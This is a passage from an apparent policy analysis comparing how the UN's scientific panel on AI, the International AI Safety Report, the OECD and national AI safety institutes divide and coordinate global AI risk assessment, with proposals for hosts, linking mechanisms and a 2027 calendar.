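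Cihon and colleagues thought a well-designed central body could be better than a loose arrangement, but that locking in a bad one would be "a fate worse than fragmentation", and they did not choose between the two in general. In the meantime, they wanted somebody to monitor whether the existing bodies contradict one another, take steps to complement one another, and fill gaps without being told to. They suggested surveys of experts, maps of who cites whom, and software that looks for contradictions in the bodies' documents. The OECD's AI policy observatory or the UN's coordination board could review the results.

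On these tests, the bodies assessing AI in 2026 do fairly well at avoiding contradictions. They have also coordinated a little, since Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the Safety Report partly to complement the UN Panel. They do worst at filling gaps, and lack material on copyright and military AI. A loose arrangement can therefore avoid conflicts and still leave out subjects that governments need covered.

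### The two-report proposal

The most detailed plan for dividing the work came out of a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative under a rule of confidentiality. Pouget and 23 co-authors published the results that August, though not all of them agreed with every point.

They began by describing an ideal assessment, which would come out at least once a year, cover every important issue, use current data, satisfy scientists and persuade governments to accept its findings. They thought no single process could do all of this because progress on one aim makes another harder to achieve.

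A broad report takes longer than a narrow one and gives governments more to fight about, but it would please more of the countries that care at least as much about missing the benefits of AI as about the dangers of advanced models. Pouget and colleagues include low-income countries in this group, along with China and France, which want to build up their own AI industries. These countries could see a narrow report on advanced AI as reflecting somebody else's priorities. Countries such as Britain and the United States, however, might complain that a broad report dilutes the discussion of risk.

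It is hard for a report to be both rigorous and current. Peer review takes time, and AI researchers often publish important work without it. Companies hold much of the newest data, and competition and legal worries affect what they share. Writers who use such material must check it themselves, which is a lot of work to repeat every year.

Governments are more likely to act on findings that they helped to write than on those of scientists working alone, however competent. But government involvement slows the work and may weaken the conclusions. Pouget and colleagues thought conclusions were most likely to be weakened where the evidence is uncertain, as with the probability of future scenarios.

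They proposed dividing the work between two reports. The UN would produce a broad report with its member states over a cycle of several years. It would follow the IPCC's example as far as governments would allow, and it could cover benefits as well as risks. The meetings would also be useful in themselves, since the officials who attended would be working on AI for their own governments and in other negotiations. The slow pace would matter less because the other report would cover the parts of the subject that change quickly.

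That other report would cover only the risks of advanced AI and come out at least once a year. Independent scientists would control the text, and governments might only endorse the list of questions. Its writers could therefore attempt forecasts and scenarios that would be hard to include in a negotiated report. It would resemble the Safety Report but have wider participation, a permanent home and long-term funding. Pouget and colleagues also wanted trusted intermediaries to collect data from companies, remove sensitive details and pass on the rest. They thought the AI safety institutes could do this.

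They considered letting the UN run both reports but advised against it, because the UN lacked a secretariat with the British institute's technical knowledge and because a political process in the same organisation could compromise the scientists' independence. But they wrote that if only one process were possible, a UN-led report would probably be the most viable.

The plan's weakness is that it needs both reports to succeed. If the UN report is slow and the scientists' report loses its funding, governments have nothing current to read. If only the scientists' report does well, governments have good evidence, but most of them had no part in producing it. Pouget and colleagues foresaw some of this and recommended keeping the British-led process going until its successor was ready.

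### Who could host the scientists' report

Pouget and colleagues judged possible hosts by four criteria:

- **Competence:** resources, connections, expertise and experience
- **Independence:** the ability to draw on many governments and companies without any of them capturing the work
- **Robustness:** the ability to keep working undistorted when members or funders quarrel
- **Global inclusiveness:** participation from a broad group of countries, including at the very least those most involved in developing and deploying advanced AI

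They applied these to the Network (which governments were still setting up), the OECD and the International Science Council. They called the ratings initial indications and meant them as comparisons between the three rather than absolute scores. The table gives each 2024 rating, followed by the rating that the facts of 2026 seem to support.

| Criterion | The Network | OECD | International Science Council |
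|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Uncertain → **Mixed** | Strong → Strong | Uncertain → Uncertain |
| Independence | Mixed → Mixed | Mixed → Mixed | Strong → Strong |
| Robustness | Strong → **Mixed** | Mixed → **Weak** | Mixed → Mixed |
| Global inclusiveness | Weak → Weak | Mixed → Mixed | Strong → Strong |

In 2024 nobody could say how competent the Network would be, because its structure was unknown. Since then its members have run three joint exercises and agreed on guidance for automated tests, and the British institute has helped produce two full editions of the Safety Report. This record would justify a rating of strong if the job were testing, but the Network publishes no joint judgement of risk.

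The Network's robustness has suffered most. In September 2026 one member's government reportedly asked companies to keep new models away from another member's testers, although Pouget and colleagues had thought serious quarrels unlikely in a small group with technical aims. The dispute interrupted one member's work, which is the kind of disruption this criterion covers. Rating the Network "weak" would still be too harsh, because the request lasted only a few weeks and the Network survived it. A report that synthesises published research also depends less on early access than testing does.

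The OECD remains competent. It has experience producing regular reports on technical subjects, and the 2026 Safety Report used its scenarios for the future of AI. Its ratings of AI capabilities are two years old, which suggests it may be too slow, but it could presumably appoint outside scientists, as the British government did.

The OECD's lower rating for robustness is more debatable. In 2024 Pouget and colleagues already saw its members starting to disagree about advanced AI. The United States has since refused to back the Safety Report. Because the OECD makes decisions by consensus, the United States could prevent it from taking on the report at all. This judgement applies only to the report, since the OECD's other work on AI has continued with American participation.

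The International Science Council's ratings stay the same, mainly because they depend on funding. It usually raises money project by project, so it could host a large yearly assessment only if governments or foundations paid for one. Without a named funder, nobody can say whether it would be competent to do the job. But its position relative to the others has improved, because the case for a host that doesn't belong to governments gets stronger as they quarrel more.

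It also comes closest to meeting the minimum for inclusiveness. China belongs to neither the Network nor the OECD, and since July 2026 it has had an international organisation of its own to promote, so it seems to have little reason to accept a junior position in somebody else's. The Council's members include scientific bodies from both China and the United States. Their membership would let scientists from both countries take part on equal terms, though it does not commit either government to anything.

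The present arrangement should be rated too, since new hosts would have to improve on it. The British institute and Mila have shown that they are competent. The arrangement's ratings for independence and robustness are both mixed, because the report depends on one government, whose own tests are part of the evidence. It is more inclusive than the Network or the OECD because it includes China, although the United States did not take part in the latest edition.

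No candidate does well on everything, as an article on the OECD's AI website concluded in 2024. If a funder came forward, the most promising choice might be to give the Council legal responsibility for the report and let the experienced staff in London and Quebec continue the daily work. A long-term grant from several sources would matter more than which body hosts the report. A host that had to ask one government for money every year would have the same problem the Safety Report has now.

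### A UN panel with governments built in

Eight months after the two-report proposal, another group at Oxford asked whether one UN body could combine the advantages of both reports. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) responded to an early draft of the UN resolution. Robert Trager was also one of the main contributors to the two-report paper.

They wanted scientists and governments to have separate roles within the same panel. An Expert Committee of 15 to 20 people would draft a yearly report. Four working groups, each with another 15 to 20 experts, would supply material on capabilities and risks, economic and social impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development. That makes 75 to 100 experts, about twice as many as the UN appointed.

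An Advisory Council of 40 member states, elected by the General Assembly, would then consider the draft. Any state on the council could add a footnote recording its disagreement, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40. A single country therefore couldn't delete a sentence, which is a big difference from the IPCC, where the text needs consensus. If the United States or China disliked a finding on its own companies, it would have to persuade 26 other governments to change it.

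The procedure also requires a two-thirds majority for the whole report, so 14 states could block it. They could use that threat to demand changes they could not win in a vote on the wording. Morse and colleagues hoped for consensus and did not explain what would happen to a report that failed. Requiring the experts to publish their text anyway, with the vote recorded, would remove most of the threat.

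The white paper also proposes stricter conflict-of-interest rules than the UN adopted. It would bar people with current ties to companies or governments from the Expert Committee, so the four members of the present Panel who work for American technology firms could not have joined the committee. Each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties, and companies would have their own advisory council. Industry could therefore still contribute its knowledge, but its employees would have less control over the final text.

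Morse and colleagues' plan kept the Safety Report but could have absorbed it later. They suggested making the British institute vice-chair of the working group on capabilities and risks, on behalf of the other institutes. This would keep the two processes coordinated and make it easier to combine the reports if governments wanted to. Pouget and colleagues had worried that a single organisation would make the scientists' work slower and less independent. The white paper's design is a reasonable way to avoid that, but nobody has tried it. Its timetable is also demanding, because 40 governments would have to consider a new report on a contested subject every year.

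### What governments created instead

The actual arrangement follows neither plan.

| | Two-report proposal, 2024 | Oxford white paper, 2025 | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the UN text | Scientists and governments together | Scientists draft; 40 states approve and can amend | 40 experts, without government approval |
| How often the UN reports | Every few years | Yearly, with working-group reports in between | Yearly, with briefs as needed |
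| What the UN covers | Many risks and benefits | Risks, impacts, access and development | Opportunities, risks and impacts, except military ones |
| Separate report on advanced AI | Yes, at least yearly | Possible, with an option to merge | Yes, two full editions so far |
| Host of the separate report | A permanent international one | The British institute would join the UN's work on risks | Britain for now; no permanent host |

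Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN's report to be broad and the other report to be fast and independent. The UN Panel has all three qualities. The Safety Report stayed independent and became narrower, as they had hoped, but it still has no permanent home. As a result, two groups of scientists review the evidence, and no group of governments has to agree to their findings.

Pouget and colleagues had warned against this kind of UN panel because they thought a purely scientific process could dilute the content on risk and lack the legitimacy that comes from involving member states. They were only partly right about dilution. The Panel's first report has very little on biological misuse, but critics accused it of giving catastrophic risk too much attention, and its first brief covered a loss of control in detail.

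The warning about legitimacy is harder to check. The Panel has a mandate from the General Assembly, and 117 states voted for its members, so it has far more political support than the Safety Report. But Pouget and colleagues wanted the slow UN process to produce agreement on findings, and states that support a panel may still disagree with what it finds.

### Do two reports still make sense?

The strongest argument against keeping both reports is that the UN Panel now does what the second report was meant to do. Pouget and colleagues wanted a separate scientific report because they expected the UN to be slow and political. But the Panel has responded to events faster than the Safety Report has, and no government can change the Panel's text. The two reports also draw on many of the same studies.

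A supporter of merging could add that money and experts are scarce. The Panel could set up a permanent group on advanced AI, recruit some of the Safety Report's writers as outside experts and publish a technical volume every year. Britain could give the UN what it now spends on the secretariat. Countries that see the Safety Report as a Western project would have a bigger part in the work, and the report's host problem would disappear. The supporter could also cite Pouget and colleagues, whose fallback is a UN report if there could be only one.

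The best argument against merging the reports is that the Panel's speed depends partly on the work it would be replacing. On biological misuse, for example, the Panel's only source was an update to the Safety Report, whose writers can spend months on a much narrower subject than the Panel's. The Panel's forty part-time members could not add that depth without dropping something else. Leaving either biological weapons or children's rights out of a merged report would let down many of the governments that read it.

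Keeping two reports also gives governments a fallback. The General Assembly can change the Panel's mandate with another resolution, and Ahmed's allegations about donors could lead governments to stop trusting the Panel. In either case, they would still have the Safety Report, which has a different secretariat and different funding. However, Bengio leads both reports, so a loss of confidence in him would damage both. Appointing a different chair for the next Safety Report would reduce that risk.

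On balance there is still a case for two reports, but the reason has changed. In 2024 the reason was that governments and scientists needed separate processes. In 2026 scientists run both processes, and the difference is that one is broad and the other deep. This is a weaker reason for having two, because one organisation could in principle publish both kinds of report. It holds as long as the UN has no team able to do the detailed work.

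The two reports could also become more distinct. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Bengio said he was committed to supporting such reporting in future, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). He also suggested adding policy options, with scientists setting out possible measures and their likely consequences without choosing between them. An official who already knows that agents can break into networks would probably learn more from these options than from another description of the danger. The Safety Report is the better place to try this, because several governments are watching the UN Panel for signs that it is prescribing policy.

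The most clearly missing part of the 2024 proposal is a text that governments have accepted. Governments could produce one without a third large report by voting each year on a few of the Panel's firmest findings. They would use the white paper's two-thirds rule and record dissents in footnotes, but would have no power to stop the scientists from publishing. Even if the United States voted against every line, other governments would have put their names to specific statements about the evidence, and their parliaments could hold them to those statements.

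If the Panel's next annual report, due in May 2027, covers biological misuse and loss of control as thoroughly as the Safety Report did, the argument for merging will be much stronger. If it is again broad and brief, governments will have a good reason to pay for a permanent host.

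## Linking the bodies without making them depend on each other

If governments keep both large reports, alongside the OECD's data and the institutes' tests, they have to decide how closely to connect them. Pouget and colleagues saw dangers both in having no ties and in having very close ones. Without ties, the UN would lack the depth of a specialist report, and the specialists would lack the UN's political weight. With very close ties, a delay or dispute in one process could spread to the other, and the writers might feel pressure to make their findings match. If the UN relied on a single outside report for its account of advanced AI, governments that felt excluded from that report might reject the UN's as well.

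The UN Panel has not explained which subjects it will leave to the Safety Report. In June 2026, the British delegate asked how the Panel would avoid duplicating that report. According to the United Nations transcript, Ressa replied after the chair had begun to close the meeting. She said that the Panel had "relied upon" the report's synthesis and would cite it.

### The links in December 2026

| Link | Evidence | What it rests on |
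|---|---|---|
| UN Panel and Global Dialogue | One resolution created both, and the Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue | A formal mandate |
| UN, OECD and EU with the Safety Report | Each nominates somebody to the report's advisory panel | Formal seats |
| UN Panel with the ITU and UNESCO | Both agencies have staff in the Panel's secretariat | A formal arrangement inside the UN |
| OECD and UN | They announced cooperation on AI in 2024 | An announcement; no joint assessment seems to have followed |
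| Safety Report and the Network | The British institute provides the report's secretariat and coordinates the Network | One institute's two roles |
| Safety Report and UN Panel | Bengio leads both, they share three other experts, and the Panel cites the report | Individuals |
| UN Panel and the Network | No direct link is apparent | Nothing so far |

The formal links are mostly weaker than the informal ones. The UN has a seat on the advisory panel and can comment on drafts of the Safety Report, but the seat belongs to the UN as an organisation, not to the UN Panel. Its value has depended on who filled it. Amandeep Gill was on the first advisory panel, according to Counter Terror Business' *International AI expert panel unveiled*, and now coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, so he is well placed to tell each group what the other is planning. The UN would lose most of this benefit if it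 nominated somebody from another office.

The staff from the ITU and UNESCO can keep their own agencies informed, but they don't connect the Panel with the OECD or the testing institutes. The cooperation that the UN and the OECD announced in 2024 could connect the Panel with the OECD if the two organisations gave it a specific task.

The informal links depend on a small group of people. In January 2025 Velasco and colleagues recommended that the AI summits engage regularly with the UN and the Network, for example by aligning meeting schedules and sharing information. Thirty people wrote the memo, including Bengio, Henry de Zoete, who now directs the British institute, and Benjamin Prud'homme, whom Bengio lists in the Safety Report's secretariat at Mila. They know each other well enough to sort out an overlap with a phone call, which is faster than any agreement between organisations. But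 there seems to be no written plan for who would do this after they left. If Bengio gave up both positions, the two reports would immediately lose their closest link.

### Seven ways to connect them

Coordinating definitions would take the least work. The OECD has defined incidents and hazards, but other basic terms still vary. Velasco and colleagues count powerful specialised systems as "advanced AI", while the Safety Report's stated scope is general-purpose AI. A very capable tool for designing proteins would therefore belong on the summits' agenda but fall outside the report's scope, even though the 2026 edition discusses such tools. The bodies could keep their own terms, and each report could print a one-page table showing where its terms differ from the others', which would take a few days. Negotiating a common text takes far longer, and it can fail without anyone noticing if the wording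 is so vague that each body keeps interpreting it in its own way.

A common format for incident reports would help assessors recognise the same event in different places. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face led to a notification to the EU authorities, press reports and a brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. If all these records carried the same reference number, assessors could avoid counting the breach three times. The Panel suggested that AI could build on experience with incident reporting in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. The OECD has already designed a form, so most of the remaining work would be for regulators to change their rules and companies to change their internal systems. Uniform records may still be mistaken for complete statistics, because many incidents are never reported.

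Staggered publication dates would give officials something recent to read all year. If two annual reports come out half a year apart instead of together, the longest gap between reports falls from twelve months to six. In 2026 the reports came out on 3 February and 1 July, about five months apart, which was close to ideal and probably accidental. Staggering does mean that each body gives up some freedom to publish just before a big meeting. It also goes wrong if one report has to wait for another.

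Observer seats let one body find out what another is planning before either has written much. The UN already has an observer seat at the Safety Report, but the Safety Report has none at the UN Panel. Offering one would cost little but be awkward. The EU told the Panel in June that organisations affiliated with its members should have no access to its internal deliberations. Mila, which Bengio founded, is one of those organisations and provides half of the Safety Report's secretariat. The other half works for the British government. An observer could still attend the meetings where the Panel chooses its topics and leave before it discusses findings. Without that limit, other governments would reasonably suspect that Britain had access to the Panel that they lacked.

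Joint workshops suit narrow technical disputes. Both reports' writers could spend two days with researchers at METR, for instance, and agree on how to describe the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. The Panel can already consult outside experts informally, so it would need money for this rather than a new mandate. Participants might agree on conclusions as well as facts, and officials might then mistake one discussion for two independent judgements. The participants could reduce that risk by publishing a list of their remaining disagreements.

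The UN could formally and publicly request the Safety Report every year. Pouget and colleagues suggested a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement setting out how the UN would use the findings and where each side's work ends. This would give the Safety Report a recognised purpose at the UN, and the UN could ask for work on subjects where its own Panel is weak, such as biological misuse. However, their plan assumed that an international organisation would host the scientists' report. Today the UN would have to sign with the British government, which could make the report look more British than it is.

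A public letter from the Panel would avoid most of that difficulty. It could list five or six questions and state that the Panel will judge the answers for itself. Ressa should probably sign it rather than Bengio, who would also be receiving it. A request still fails if the Panel treats the answer as finished work and stops looking at other evidence, or if the Safety Report begins choosing topics to please the UN.

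The most demanding tool is the trusted intermediary that Pouget and colleagues proposed for confidential company data. A review of major developers, cited in an article on the OECD's AI website, found that they published almost nothing about AI's effects. An intermediary could handle test results, figures on model use, and records of harm, and combine them before publishing anything.

Using a shared intermediary would also reduce correspondence. If five assessors each ask twelve companies for the same data, they need 60 separate exchanges, compared with 17 if everyone deals with the intermediary. American aviation already uses this approach. Pilots report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes the identifying details and has no power to punish them.

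Combined data can still reveal what each company reported. If only two companies report how many requests for help with biological weapons they blocked, and the intermediary publishes the total, each company can subtract its own number and learn its rival's. The intermediary would need more contributors or have to publish ranges. It would also need secure computers, lawyers, steady funding, and technical staff who can spot flattering data. Governments might have to require reporting or promise companies some legal protection for what they disclose.

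The government institutes could act as the intermediary, as Pouget and colleagues suggested, but a company will be less candid with a regulator such as the EU's AI Office. The interruption of British access in September 2026 is a further reason for caution. If every assessor relied on the same intermediary, they would all lose their data if it lost access, and any error in its data would reach all of them. A trial with one narrow set of figures would be wiser than sending all data through one intermediary, and assessors should keep the right to ask companies directly.

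### A calendar for 2027

| Date | Event | Status in December 2026 | What it could feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Deadline for companies' reports to the OECD | Announced | Both large reports |
| February, or shortly before the June summit | Third edition of the Safety Report | Not confirmed | The UN Panel if early, the summit if late |
| May | UN Panel's annual report and the Global Dialogue in New York | Planned | The summit |
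| 21–22 June | AI summit in Geneva | Announced | Questions for the next round of assessments |
| From September | UN review of the Global Digital Compact | Planned | Decisions about the future of the Dialogue and the Panel |

Officials should plan for the New York session of the Dialogue and the review of the Compact as two separate events. The UN's FAQ says the two coincide, but the review is part of the General Assembly's 82nd session, which doesn't open until September 2027.

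The Safety Report's date affects the rest of the calendar most. Both full editions came out shortly before an AI summit, and the 2026 edition was meant to inform the summit in India later that month, according to the announcement on PR Newswire. The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The next report will appear around February if it stays on a yearly schedule, or in May or June if it follows the summits.

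Publishing the new edition in February would be better than in June, because the UN Panel would then have about three months to read it, check its main claims and disagree where necessary before its own report in May. A June edition would come out within weeks of the Panel's report, and officials might then wait almost a year for another full report from either group. The Panel would also have only the 2026 edition to draw on, and the evidence in it would be about 17 months old.

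The Panel can avoid being delayed by other bodies if it sets a cut-off date, say the end of March, and uses whatever they have published by then. It should not wait even for a report that is nearly ready. Suppose three reports each have a 90% chance of being finished on time. If each has to wait for the one before it, the chance that the third comes out on time is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. With a cut-off date, that chance stays at 90%, although the third report may have less material.

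A late Panel report would do more harm than a late Safety Report, because governments have scheduled no session of the Dialogue after May. They could take the findings to the Geneva summit a few weeks later, but that is a separate event with its own agenda. In 2026 the Panel published only five days before the Dialogue. If it published in mid-April 2027, delegates would have at least two weeks to read the report, though the evidence would be slightly older. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* offers another way to save time. The Panel's working groups would release their own reports as preliminary drafts as soon as the groups had approved them, so other assessors could start using a chapter before the whole report was ready.

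Switzerland's summit in June could link the bodies, although its published outline gives neither large report a formal role. Switzerland wants the summit to connect rule-making, science, technology and practical uses, and France told the General Assembly that the Panel's first report would prepare the way for Geneva. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports a budget of nearly six million francs and names Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, as the official responsible. If the Safety Report comes out in February, a short Key Update in early June could set out for the summit what has changed since then and where the writers disagree with the Panel. Governments could then use both meetings to suggest subjects for the Panel's next thematic brief, which could appear in September, as the first one did.

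Passing findings along this chain can make them look newer than they are. A measurement from November 2026 could enter the Safety Report in February, the Panel's report in May and a minister's speech in June. The minister would be citing a month-old document for a seven-month-old measurement. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.6 months, it would have almost tripled in that time. Each report should therefore give the date of the original measurement beside any figure it borrows.

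### Signs an outsider can check

Explained disagreements are the best sign that the links are working. When the next reports come out, a reader can look up two or three subjects on which the 2026 reports differed, such as the pace of progress or loss of control, and see whether the new reports explain the difference. If the reports contradict each other without comment, the writers are probably not reading each other closely. If the reports suddenly agree on everything, including matters that divide other researchers, the writers may be coordinating too much.

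The reference lists are almost as easy to check. A reader can count how many of the most important claims have a citation to an original study rather than to another assessment. For the UN Panel, biological misuse is the obvious test, because its first report cited only an update to the Safety Report on that subject. If the May report cites several original studies on it, including some that the Safety Report did not use, that would mean the Panel had examined the evidence itself.

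Repeated requests to companies are harder to see from outside because much of the correspondence is private. But the OECD publishes its questionnaire, and anyone can compare it with the forms that regulators publish. Some repetition is reasonable, because a regulator may need an answer it can enforce. It is a bad sign when several bodies ask the same companies the same question in slightly different words, because the companies have to repeat the work and nobody can compare the answers. Companies will probably complain about this in public, though they also have an interest in answering fewer questions.

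Comparing the bodies' plans shows which topics none of them has claimed. In June the EU suggested nine subjects for the UN Panel's thematic briefs, including education, the environment and labour markets. Two of them, cybersecurity and malicious use by non-state actors, already had long sections in the Safety Report. Ressa's list added space, quantum technology, legal and judicial systems, and financial markets. Neither list named copyright, which both large reports had neglected. If each body published the topics it planned to cover every January, along with those it was leaving to others, readers could spot such a gap months before the reports came out.
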